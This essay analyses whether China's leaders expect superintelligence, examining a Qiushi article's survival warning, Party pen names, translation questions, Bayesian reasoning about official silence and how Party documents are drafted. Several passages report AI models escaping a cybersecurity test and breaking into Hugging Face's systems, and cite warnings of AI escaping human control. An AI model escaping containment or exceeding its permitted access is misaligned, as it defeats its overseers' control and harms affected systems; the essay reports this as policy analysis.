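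On 27 November Qiushi's website republished the first part of the article as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The editors cut the remedies and the opening quotation from Xi but kept the sentence on survival word for word. They also kept everything around it, so they did not single it out. But foreign commentators had already noticed the sentence, and the editors could easily have dropped it, so it is unlikely to have slipped into the journal by accident.

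### Who signs as Qing Yuan

Qiushi gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which is probably a pen name, though it could be a real person's name. Party publications often use pen names for articles written by a group of staff or officials, and many of these names are puns. People's Daily signs many commentaries on foreign affairs "Zhong Sheng" (钟声), literally "the sound of a bell", which also sounds like a short form of "voice of China". Qiushi has used "Qiu Shi" (秋石), which differs from the journal's own name only in its characters and tones. "Qing Yuan" sounds the same as 清源, "to clear the source", which is half of a stock phrase about setting ideas straight. That meaning would suit a pen name for the journal's own articles, but it doesn't prove that Qing Yuan is one.

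Specialists who study the Party press usually treat articles signed with a house pen name as semi-authoritative. These articles carry more weight than an individual contributor's opinion, because the publication's own staff have written or commissioned them, but less than editorials or articles signed "commentator" or "editorial department". The leadership can let a publication try out an argument under a pen name and ignore it later.

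People inside the Central Committee's journal were willing to make the warning themselves if Qing Yuan is a pen name of this kind, but only to print it if Qing Yuan is an outside scholar. In either case, editors approved the sentence, but it does not commit the Politburo. Qing Yuan quotes Xi repeatedly in the article but does not attribute the warning to him.

### A new high point or the journal's own opinion

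Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest language on existential risk (risk that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future) to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements and of reactions to the article, reports his view. It also mentions a more cautious reading, that the article expresses the journal's own view and does not signal a change of policy.

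A commentary from four months earlier supports Sheehan. On 24 July, Qiushi's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), signed Zhong Yan (钟言), another byline that gives no post. It responded to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and Elon Musk's warning that it could threaten human survival. Zhong Yan also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The commentary concluded that a growing number of people regard loss of control as a real risk.

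The claim of a threat to survival appeared in July on a website, as a foreigner's opinion, and by November in the printed journal, in the writer's own voice. Zeng had said equally stark things in January, but in an interview.

There is also good evidence for the cautious reading. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke 2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction, although American researchers had spent the previous week warning about it. Chen's main concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could damage, followed by cyber threats. If the leadership had decided to warn of extinction, Chen would have been an obvious person to do it. The leadership could still have made that decision between September and November, but a new line would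 normally spread through many outlets within days, and one sentence with a reprint on the same journal's website falls well short of that.

Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming edited the July commentary, and Qiushi's website lists them as the planners of the 27 November reprint. This too looks more like the continuing interest of a few editors than an instruction from above, although they may have been following instructions.

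Sheehan and the cautious readers can both be right, because a warning can reach a new level of authority without changing policy, though it may still matter later. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, draws on Sheehan's argument that a "world of ideas" below the leadership inspires and shapes Chinese policy. If that is how policy develops, the Qiushi sentence is poor evidence of what Xi believed in November 2026 but fairly good evidence of which ideas were available to his advisers.

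### Whether 智能爆发 means "intelligence explosion"

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, arguing that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines, which would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. A common Chinese translation is 智能爆炸, where 爆炸 is the ordinary word for a bomb's explosion. A Sina Finance column from August 2026, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"), uses the term for a phase in which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year or less.

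Qing Yuan used 爆发, a word for volcanic eruptions or the outbreak of war that can also describe any sudden surge. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as "intelligence burst". If they are right, Qing Yuan may have meant only that AI is currently improving very fast.

The word 爆发 doesn't settle which meaning is intended, since Chinese biologists also use it for the Cambrian explosion. The grammar slightly favours the looser meaning, a general surge in AI. Qing Yuan writes that AI could develop unexpected goals "in the course of" the 智能爆发, as though this were already happening or certain to happen. It would be odd to assume runaway self-improvement so casually.

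The context is stronger evidence for the technical meaning. The literature on AI safety discusses the intelligence explosion alongside escape from human constraint, goals that diverge from what people intended and a threat to survival. Qing Yuan had also just described agents that keep evolving by themselves. The writer had most likely come across the concept and used a slightly unusual translation. It is less clear that Qing Yuan had thought through what an intelligence explosion would involve, and the warning about human survival does not depend on it.

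### Whether the subject is forbidden

Chinese leaders may be silent about superintelligence because it and human extinction are taboo subjects in Chinese politics. Fang Shimin, a Chinese science writer known for exposing academic fraud, came close to this view in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (October 2026), a scathing post on China's enthusiasm for AI. He wrote that a debate like the American one about whether AI might wipe out humanity would not arise in China, and that the authorities could not possibly allow it.

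This was already wrong as a claim about what people can publish. The dialogue with Zeng had appeared nine months earlier, and Zhong Yan's commentary in July. On 10 September the Guangming Daily website carried a Global Times report, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), that Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A week later the magazine 南风窗 ran a long article, *"拔掉插头也没用"，AI吓跑工程师* (2026) ("'Pulling the plug won't help': AI scares off an engineer"), about a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. It explained his fear of superintelligence in detail and with some sympathy.

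Fang's claim is better supported if he meant an open political argument. Americans were debating laws and an emergency off switch, and their most powerful AI executives were calling for a slowdown. None of these Chinese articles attacks the Chinese government's plans for AI. Zhong Yan blamed the July incident on America's market-led approach and wrote that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. Zeng did recommend slowing down, but presented this as something humanity should do.

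In September, after Trump began using "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The reply shows that the American term did not alarm Chinese diplomats, but not how they view the technology, because Trump had only renamed existing AI and the spokesperson went on calling it "artificial intelligence".

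These publications make a general taboo very unlikely. They also count against the idea that the leaders want to keep the Chinese public from thinking about superintelligence, since leaders with that aim would be especially unlikely to allow the subject in People's Daily and Qiushi. But the leaders could still have reasons to avoid a subject that they let others discuss. If Zeng is wrong, a scientist has made a mistake, whereas officials would study the same sentence from Xi and try to act on it.

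### Warnings without dates

The Party press has printed predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive, but they come from foreigners. Zhong Yan cites Musk's prediction that AI could surpass human intelligence across the board by 2030, and the Global Times report takes its "within this decade" from Anthropic's researchers. In the commercial press, the Sina column likewise takes its forecast of AGI before 2030 from *Situational Awareness*, an American report. Zhong Yan, Qing Yuan and Zeng, in China Daily's excerpts, offer no dates of their own.

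The warnings in Party newspapers and journals, like the leaders' talk of loss of control, reveal little about timing. Qing Yuan uses "could" for both the unexpected goals and the threat to survival, and elsewhere describes AI's prospects as highly uncertain.

The more urgent-sounding claim, that frontier models "already" show signs of escaping human constraint, is about the present. The Hugging Face break-in would be enough to justify it, and the models that carried it out were well short of superintelligence.

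Qing Yuan's advice does not suggest a short timeline either. The article recommends that rival powers start with the least sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and move on to harder ones as trust grows. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would probably want to start with frontier models, but Qing Yuan explains the slow start as a concession to geopolitics, which puts broad agreement out of reach for now.

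## What the silence could mean and how to weigh it

The leadership texts contain no forecast of superhuman AI, so analysts have to judge what China's leaders expect from what the texts leave out. Some infer that the leaders do not expect superintelligence soon. But leaders who did expect it might have published much the same texts, either because convention keeps such forecasts out of official documents or because they chose to withhold their views.

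### The case for disbelief

Chan makes the fullest case that the leaders do not expect AGI soon. He starts with doubts in China about whether today's methods can produce AGI, which he thinks are reflected in people's timelines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The closest Chinese equivalent Chan mentions is a senior DeepSeek researcher's warning that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years, and he says even a warning like that is rare.

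Chan also finds that Chinese discussions of AGI lack the American idea that the winner takes all. At a summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yang Qiang recalled that the internet started in the United States and that China then caught up and led in consumer applications such as WeChat. Chan argues that policymakers put AI in the same class as electricity or the internet, and he writes that "nobody 'won' the internet." Policymakers want to spread AI through the economy, as they did with earlier technologies in the campaigns for "informatization" and "digitization".

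Of these points, only the doubt about current methods is a reason to expect AGI to arrive late. A leader could expect AGI within five years and still think China would quickly catch up, or see it as an extraordinarily powerful successor to electricity. We also know how policymakers classify AI mainly from their public documents, so the classification is not independent evidence that those documents reflect disbelief.

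Chan's evidence about what the government did is more useful, because it does not depend on what officials chose to write. He argues that a government racing to build AGI would have moved faster to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible. In early 2026 Beijing was instead trying to balance some imports against support for its own chipmakers. It showed no sign of taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to pool their computing power. It was also promoting open-source models, although a country racing for a decisive lead would presumably keep its best work secret.

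All this is good evidence against a sprint, but weaker evidence about what the leaders expect. A government that expected superintelligence in ten years rather than two might well put its own chip industry first, since Washington could cut off imports at any time. Openness also helps a country that is behind by attracting users and outside developers to its models.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate says an early state "megaproject" on AI came to only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, but the money was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft. The sceptic's best evidence is an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000,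 but scattered them among small data centres, where many sat underused. The believer blames American export controls for the lack of big clusters. The sceptic answers that China had the chips but lacked anyone who believed in AGI strongly enough to put them in one place.

That describes early 2025, and ChinaTalk warned at the time that its arguments could soon be out of date. The evidence also concerns investors and companies at least as much as the leadership.

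Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that most of the leaders' advisers "remain unconvinced" that AGI is imminent. If leaders take their expectations from advisers, this is closer to direct evidence than anything in the published texts, though the essay doesn't name the advisers. They add that it is unclear whether the top leaders see AGI as desirable. This makes it harder to infer disbelief from silence, because leaders who expected AGI but feared it would also decline to make it a national target.

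Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington that spring why AI had not done more to destabilise US-China relations. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and heard what some American labs were saying, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". His question is difficult for anyone who thinks Chinese leaders expect transformative AI, and the panel largely left it unanswered. Rinehart's answer is that Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term adoption. He quotes a report that most delegates at an annual session of the national legislature saw AGI as a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI moonshot the year before.

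Another possible answer is that Xi expects China to catch up quickly, as Yao Shunyu of Tencent does. But disbelief is the simpler explanation, and some American analysts who worry about a race accept it too. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said in December 2025 that China did not strike him as "that AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI is only years away).

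### The case for convention

The convention reading explains the silence by the purpose of leadership texts. Leaders use five-year plans and State Council opinions to instruct ministries, provinces and state companies. A provincial official can act on a call for data centres, engineers and early-warning systems, but could do little with a prediction that machines will outthink people by 2035. Leaders who privately expected this would still have to turn it into orders for chips, talent and safety monitoring, and the texts already contain many such orders.

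The April 2025 Politburo readout, which left out language models as well as AGI, supports this reading. The reading also explains why the texts give dates for adopting AI but not for what it will be able to do. Officials have some control over how fast hospitals and factories adopt a technology, so the leadership can hold them to a date, but no official can promise when a machine will match a human.

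However, leadership texts also contain judgements about the world. The "AI+" opinions refer to a "revolutionary leap" in the productive forces, and Xi has called the risks of AI "unprecedented". Drafters who can include phrases like these could also include one about machines surpassing people. Convention therefore makes silence likely, but not certain, among leaders who expect superintelligence. If convention fully explains the silence, evidence of what the leaders believe has to come from elsewhere.

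### The case for withholding

The believer in ChinaTalk's debate thinks Chinese leaders "don't want to freak out American policymakers even more". A fuller version of the argument would be that leaders who shared Washington's view of what AGI could do would have good reason to hide that view while China still needed foreign chips. They could pursue AGI under the same slogans as the ordinary AI industry, and through the same universities, companies and data centres.

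Chan argues against the possibility that the Chinese government is hiding its talk of AGI. He points out that a think tank under the industry ministry published a report in January 2026 that explicitly discusses AGI. Beijing and Chongqing also have local state-run institutes for general AI, and the one in Beijing has the stated goal of reaching AGI by brain-inspired methods. He adds that if the government wanted to hide such language, it would probably try to stop company heads from using it so often in public.

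Part of this reply conflicts with the rest of his article. He cites the Politburo's 2023 reference to general AI as an example of officials discussing AGI openly, but he has already argued that the phrase meant something more like general-purpose AI. If so, it shows no openness about AGI. His point about companies is stronger, since executives such as Eddie Wu of Alibaba have kept talking about superintelligence in public.

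But the leaders could let executives talk about superintelligence, since the talk attracts investment and engineers, and still keep their own expectations private. Foreign governments can dismiss a chief executive's forecast as salesmanship, but would find it much harder to dismiss the same forecast from Xi. The freedom of companies to speak is therefore hardly evidence that leaders aren't hiding only their own expectations. There is little evidence that they are, either, because leaders who secretly expect superintelligence could publish the same texts as leaders who don't expect it.

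### Whether the leaders are silent at all

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang would reject the premise of this debate. In their interview with Kuo, they say that Chinese and Western writers are talking about "the same endgame". A report on Wuhan by CSET, the Georgetown research centre where both work, describes the city's "AGI initiatives" and argues that exposing AI to real-world challenges helps China move toward general AI. If so, the usual contrast between a China focused on practical uses and an America obsessed with AGI is misleading, because putting AI into factories and city government may be a way to make it more general.

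The Jamestown Foundation likewise holds that adoption and frontier research reinforce each other, and much of its evidence comes from local governments. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in late 2023 its government co-hosted a national competition involving more than 300 project teams. In 2025 Shanghai named embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence among the branches of its AGI programme. Local governments clearly name general AI as an aim, but it is harder to tell how much they mean by it. The Anhui competition was for applications, and a city that wants national support has a reason to use the latest national phrase to describe its subsidies.

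For the central government, the argument depends more on translation. At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry told its units to plan for both 通用大模型 and industry-specific models, and the Jamestown Foundation concluded that AGI had become part of the "operating system" of national industrial strategy. But 通用大模型 only means general-purpose large models, such as those behind chatbots. In the passage that ChinaTalk quotes, the 2026 five-year plan calls for these models in the sentence right after its clause on general AI, so the planners apparently saw a difference between the two. This undermines the foundation's reading of the ministry's meeting, though it slightly strengthens the case that the plan's clause on general AI refers to AGI.

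The foundation also takes Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty as a sign that "the Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable. Wu runs a private company, so his remarks on stage are not evidence of the Politburo's opinion.

Its boldest claim is that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". A statement presupposes something if it makes little sense otherwise. For example, saying you have given up smoking presupposes that you used to smoke. Xi's call to explore uncharted areas of AI makes perfect sense without AGI ambitions, so it doesn't presuppose them. The best defence of the claim is that Xi was promoting the 2017 plan, which does mention general AI, but a leader can promote a plan without having each of its research topics in mind.

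The claim also has a logical problem. The Jamestown Foundation treats later uses of the term as signs that AGI had become an explicit goal. If naming AGI is evidence of an ambition to build it, leaving it out must be at least slight evidence against that ambition, so an analyst cannot consistently count both in favour.

In 2026, after the release of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, an essay in The Wire China argued that some observers had wrongly thought Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. It traced the mistake to analyses that took Beijing's interest in economic applications as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled". The models are strong evidence that the labs want to work at the frontier, but they do not show what the leaders expect from AI, because a government can welcome better models for purely economic reasons.

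The objection is partly right. Chinese leaders have named general AI as something to develop, and some of the drafters may have meant AGI. Even so, the leadership texts don't mention superintelligence or give any date for human-level AI.

### How far silence should move a belief

To weigh that absence, we need a specific hypothesis, such as that China's top leaders expect superintelligence within about ten years. The evidence is that no known leadership text up to July 2026 mentions superintelligence.

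Silence is evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small to see from Earth. Nobody would have seen the teapot even if it existed, so the lack of sightings should not change anyone's mind about whether it does. They contrast this with someone who says nothing when a partner accuses them of an affair. A faithful person would probably have denied it, so the silence is evidence that the accusation is true.

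Bayes' rule shows how informative a silence is:

Posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of silence if the leaders expect superintelligence ÷ probability of silence if they do not)

The prior odds are the odds someone gives the hypothesis before considering the silence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the silence doesn't change the odds, and the further it falls below 1, the more the silence counts against the hypothesis.

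As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that the leaders expect superintelligence, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose leaders who expect it would stay silent with probability 0.7, and leaders who do not would stay silent with probability 0.98. The other 0.02 allows for leaders who mention the idea to dismiss it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers them from 0.25 to about 0.18, which is a probability of about 15 percent.

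In a hypothetical set of 1,000 leaderships, 200 expect superintelligence, and 140 of those stay silent about it. The other 800 do not expect it, and 784 of those stay silent. Of the 924 silent leaderships, 140, or about 15 percent, expect superintelligence.

If leaders who expected superintelligence had only a 0.1 probability of staying silent, 20 of the 200 would stay silent, and the probability that silent leaders expect superintelligence would fall to about 2.5 percent. The table gives the result for other values and starting points, always with a 0.98 probability of silence for leaders who do not expect superintelligence.

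| Chance that leaders who expect it stay silent | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 15% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 2.1% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9% |

Analysts who treat the silence as strong evidence of disbelief are in effect assuming a value near the bottom of the table, while those who attribute it to convention or withholding are assuming one near the top. Analysts who agree on how informative the silence is can still disagree about what the leaders believe, because they started with different probabilities. An analyst who starts at 50 percent and thinks the silence quite informative, at 0.4, ends up at 29 percent, which is higher than the estimate of someone who starts at 20 percent and learns nothing from the silence.

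The same arithmetic applies to the withholding reading. Even if leaders who expected superintelligence were certain to stay silent, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.98, which would raise a probability of 20 percent to just 20.3 percent. The silence is therefore almost no evidence of secrecy, even though secrecy could explain it. An analyst who thinks the leaders are hiding something needs other evidence, such as a leak or unexplained spending.

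### When a denial would have been useful

The figure of 0.98 is based on the assumption that leaders who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to say so. But Chinese leaders who thought AGI was far off could truthfully deny racing towards it, which might weaken the American case for export controls.

In Young and colleagues' model of cases like this, speakers tend to fall silent when what they want others to believe conflicts with the need to be accurate. The researchers tested the model on 325 British participants, who read about a politician ignoring a question about the effects of tax reforms. Participants tended to take the silence as a sign that the reforms had gone badly. They drew stronger conclusions if the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and if the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal.

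By the same reasoning, the lack of a clear Chinese denial is slightly suspicious. If leaders who did not expect superintelligence would stay silent with a probability of only 0.8, and those who did with 0.7, then a 20 percent probability that they expect it would fall only to about 18 percent. But the adjustment should probably be smaller, because the politician in the experiment had ignored a direct question, whereas journalists rarely get to ask Xi anything in public.

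The model also allows for speakers who are silent because they don't know the answer. China's leaders may never have settled on a view about superintelligence. The calculation above counts such leaders as not expecting it, along with leaders who have studied the idea and rejected it. Silence doesn't show which group they belong to, but the difference matters for policy because undecided leaders might change course quickly after one impressive AI model or one persuasive briefing.

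### How a belief might fail to reach print

The philosopher Timothy McGrew has proposed a way to estimate how likely a source was to mention an event. As Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, the method multiplies the probabilities that the author would have noticed the event, that the author would then have recorded it, and that the record would have survived. The result is a rough estimate of the chance of finding a mention. If each probability is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 to 79 percent. If each is 0.67, the chance of finding a mention is only 30 percent, and silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 to less than 60 percent.

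McGrew's questions need some adjustment for Chinese leaders. Leaders know what they expect, so noticing is not an issue. Recording becomes the chance that the expectation gets into a draft, which is low under the convention reading. Survival becomes the chance that the leaders then let it into the published version, which is low under the withholding reading. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the first chance is 0.6 and the second is 0.5. The chance of a public mention is then 0.3, and the chance of silence is 0.7, as in the first example. Both readings can be partly true, and their combined effect can make silence the most likely result even if neither obstacle is overwhelming.

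Silence is weaker evidence when the source is second-hand. Milstead discusses a Victorian argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. For such a mention to reach us, Papias and Eusebius would each have had to notice the gospels and record them, and both records would have had to survive. With six steps instead of three, each needs a probability of 0.95 to produce the same rise from 50 to 79 percent.

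Politburo readouts are official summaries of what Xi told a closed meeting, so an omission may be the editor's choice. His published speeches are not summaries, so an omission from them is better evidence about him, although other people help write them.

Many philosophers and historians conclude that silence is weak evidence unless a mention was highly likely. Brewer objects in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that scientists who study the deep past often draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little reason to expect a find, and argues that they are justified because the absence helps them investigate related hypotheses. This is a reasonable defence of studying the Chinese silence, which raises questions about drafting and secrecy that researchers can investigate. But it does not make the silence stronger evidence of what the leaders believe.

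### Why ten silent texts are not ten independent tests

Many silent texts together may be weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose an analyst has ten such texts and applies the ratio of 0.7 to 0.98, or about 0.71, to each. The ten ratios multiply to about 0.035, which would lower the analyst's probability that the leaders expect superintelligence from 20 percent to below 1 percent. This would seem close to proof that they do not expect it.

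But this calculation is valid only if the leaders decide separately for each text whether to mention superintelligence. If the drafters of all ten texts copy one approved formula, there was only one decision, so the first text contains nearly all the evidence. The right answer then stays close to 15 percent.

The Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, which concerns arguments about the empty tomb of Jesus, describes the correct method. It is to estimate how likely each source's silence was, given that the earlier sources were also silent. Suppose that after one silent text, leaders who expected superintelligence would leave it out of each later text with probability 0.97, and leaders who did not expect it would do so with probability 0.99. All ten texts together would then lower the probability that leaders expected superintelligence from 20 percent to about 13 percent. The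 nine later texts would account for less of that drop than the first.

The leadership texts are partly independent of one another as evidence. The State Council's 2017 plan and Xi's July 2026 address to an international conference, for example, had different drafters, audiences and purposes. But the earliest texts are weak evidence of present beliefs, because leaders who had no thought of superintelligence in 2018 could have come to expect it by 2026. Silence is most informative when it is recent and the occasion gave leaders a new reason to mention superintelligence. Xi's July speech is probably the best example, because he was already talking about thinking machines and loss of control at a conference where others were discussing superintelligence.

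Analysts can also count the same silence twice. Someone might start with a low probability that Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously, on the grounds that officials never talk about it, and then lower that probability again because the leadership texts do not mention it. The starting probability has to come from other evidence, such as government spending, the views of government advisers and leaders' meetings with company founders.

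A single mention could matter much more than many omissions. In the first example, leaders who expect superintelligence mention it with probability 0.3 and the others with probability 0.02, a ratio of 15 to 1. One mention would therefore raise the analyst's 20 percent to 79 percent, if its wording gave no further clue. This helps explain why foreign readers examine every new phrase. The rank of a text also matters, because the ratio applies to leadership texts and would be much smaller for a sentence in a journal that prints many people's opinions.

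### The number that matters most

The most important thing to estimate is the chance that leaders who expected superintelligence would still leave it out of all their public texts. If that chance is 0.7 or higher, the silence should hardly change anyone's mind, however many texts share it. If it is close to 0.1, the silence is strong evidence that the leaders do not expect superintelligence soon. We cannot estimate this chance from the texts themselves. The best evidence would come from cases where we know from other sources what leaders expected and can check whether they said so in public.

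## How Party documents are drafted and what they leave out

A team of officials drafts a text such as a five-year plan, many other people comment on it, and the top leaders have to agree on the result. A leader's belief can be left out at any of these stages, so the final text may not mention superintelligence even if leaders expected it.

### From drafting group to final text

The political scientist Wu Guoguang, who helped draft Party documents in the 1980s, calls governing through such documents "documentary politics". *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, sets out his account of the process. The leaders choose a drafting team and tell it what they want. The team researches and writes a draft, which leaders and other interested parties revise at length. Finally, a senior body, typically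 the Politburo, approves the text.

The Central Committee's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan were drafted in much this way. According to China Daily (2026), Xi set requirements for the early planning in July 2024. He headed the drafting group, with Li Qiang and three other Politburo Standing Committee members as deputies. The group first met in February 2025. Xi (2025) said in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee* that six teams went to 12 provinces and regions, while Party and state departments studied 35 topics. An online consultation drew more than three million comments, which staff condensed into about 1,500 suggestions. In August the group sent a draft to selected Party members, retired leaders and others, received 452 opinions and made 218 changes. The Standing Committee reviewed drafts three times and the Politburo twice before the Central Committee met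 in October.

Xi wanted to present the process as democratic, so he may have exaggerated how much the consultation mattered. He did not list the 35 topics or say which suggestions the group turned down, so outsiders would not know whether anyone proposed a line on superintelligence.

The plan's outline reflects what leaders thought in 2025, which helps to date its omission of superintelligence. The Central Committee approved the proposals more than two months before People's Daily printed its dialogue on superintelligence in January 2026, though officials could still add detail until the legislature approved the full plan in March. The next plan is not due until 2031, so if leaders changed their minds in 2026, a speech or a Politburo readout could show it years earlier.

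Zhao Shukai worked in rural policy research for nearly forty years and drafted documents and speeches for senior officials. In *Ghostwriters of Reform*, Zhao (2025) compares drafting to "dancing in shackles", because a drafter has to say something useful while keeping to set phrases and the leaders' intentions. It takes particular skill to find wording that leaders who disagree can all accept. Zhao gives the example of Yang Kunchuan, the main drafter of a 1980 document that restricted household farming to a few backward areas. Yang wanted household farming everywhere and went from room to room in a Beijing hotel to win over provincial Party secretaries, but he wrote what the leadership had decided.

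Compromise wording may not match any single leader's opinion. If some of the Politburo expected superintelligence within ten years and others thought it was a fantasy, a good drafter would look for a phrase that committed them to neither view, such as the plan's promise to "explore" paths to general AI. But leaders who all agreed that the subject was minor might have approved the same phrase.

Zhao's experience is also relevant to the remarks that Xinhua attributes to Xi at Politburo study sessions. Zhao was the main lecturer at one of these sessions in 2006, under Xi's predecessor, and also had to draft the speech that the general secretary would give afterwards. If this practice continued, specialists may have chosen many of the words in the April 2025 readout on AI. Xi would still have had to approve them, but we could infer less about him from the absence of a term.

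### Fixed formulations

Drafters have little freedom to invent terms. In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics*, Schoenhals (1992) examined how closely the Party manages its fixed formulations, or tifa. He called this regulated language "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state", in a passage quoted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*. Mao Zedong said in 1963 that one correct formulation would make the whole nation flourish and one incorrect formulation would make it decline, a remark that *Speaking in Formulae Fitting the Traditional Culture* (2020) takes from Schoenhals' book.

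Party officials treat a formulation as an exact statement of a political judgement, so a change of wording implies a change of judgement. Wang gives several examples. In 1953 the Central Committee told Party committees, ministries and newspapers to replace the slogan "technology leans to one side" with "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union". In 1986 a group working on political reform agreed on what it wanted to do and then debated for two days what to call it. In 2013 the leadership announced a shift in economic policy by changing one adjective, describing the market's role in allocating resources as "decisive" instead of "fundamental".

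Officials then repeat the approved words to show their loyalty. Wang found 40 references to an "integrated approach to development and security" in Chinese newspapers from 2019. The Central Committee endorsed the phrase in 2020, and the number rose to 655 that year and 1,594 in 2021.

A leader therefore can't mention superintelligence in passing, as a chief executive can. Someone would first have to choose between 超级智能 and 超级人工智能, and decide whether to present superintelligence as a goal, a danger or a possibility. Officials across the country would then repeat the chosen term, and some would probably start local superintelligence programmes. Leaders who privately took the idea seriously might well prefer to wait before mentioning it in public.

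Because approved wording is so valued, drafters also copy from earlier texts, which is one reason the documents that don't mention superintelligence are only partly independent of one another. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones", and the State Council's "AI+" opinions of 2025 encourage talented researchers to do the same. Those opinions promise a "revolutionary leap" in the productive forces, and so does the 2026 five-year plan. But where the opinions also refer to a transformation of the "relations of production", the plan refers to a transformation of 生产方式, roughly "ways of producing", which sounds less like a new stage of history.

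### How long a new term takes to enter

A new term has no fixed route into a leadership text. Party members usually argue over wording in internal papers that outsiders cannot read, and scholars at Party institutions contribute advisory reports. One or two signed articles may appear publicly before a leader uses the term in a speech and a plan or congress report confirms it. Some terms skip steps. Analysts can partly reconstruct the routes of a few terms.

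| Wording | Earliest known step | Later steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "World-class military" | Military textbook sets the goal of a "world-class air force", 2013 | Xi, 2016; Party congress report, 2017 | About 4 years |
| Development and security as equal priorities | Xi's speeches, 2014 | Central Committee, 2020; five-year plan, 2021 | 6 to 7 years |
| Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI | Similar mechanisms in national ethics guidelines, 2021 | Xi, April 2025; "AI+" opinions, August 2025; five-year plan, March 2026 | About 4 years to reach Xi, 5 to reach the plan |
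| "AI+" | Government work report, 2024 | "AI+" opinions, August 2025; five-year plan, March 2026 | 2 years |
| AI as a global public good | Scientists' statement in Venice, 2024 | Xi, April 2025; "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | About a year |

Huanqiu's *重大部署!中国"人工智能+"行动"路线图"来了* (2025), an article on the Global Times website, gives the dates for "AI+" before the five-year plan. The term's public record begins near the top of the political system, in a State Council text, so any earlier debate was not public.

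The phrase about monitoring and warning better shows how an idea about AI safety can reach the leadership. In DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 session, Wagner and Zhou call the wording new but trace similar mechanisms to the ethics guidelines and to a revision of the national emergency plan two months before the session. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says in the same forum that Xi borrowed "global public good" from the Venice Statement, a product of an international dialogue on AI safety. The phrase is common in diplomacy, so Xi's drafters could have found it elsewhere. If Singer is right, an idea from foreign and Chinese safety researchers reached Xi in about a year. That would make it harder to attribute his silence on superintelligence to slow procedures alone, since people had been discussing the concept for much longer.

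In the slowest case in the table, Xi began to argue in 2014 that security should rank equally with economic development, which the Party had long put first. But the Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the 2016 five-year plan still put development first. Wang interprets this as quiet resistance by other leaders, which ended only in 2020. So for about six years, the Party's most authoritative collective texts did not fully reflect a view its top leader openly held.

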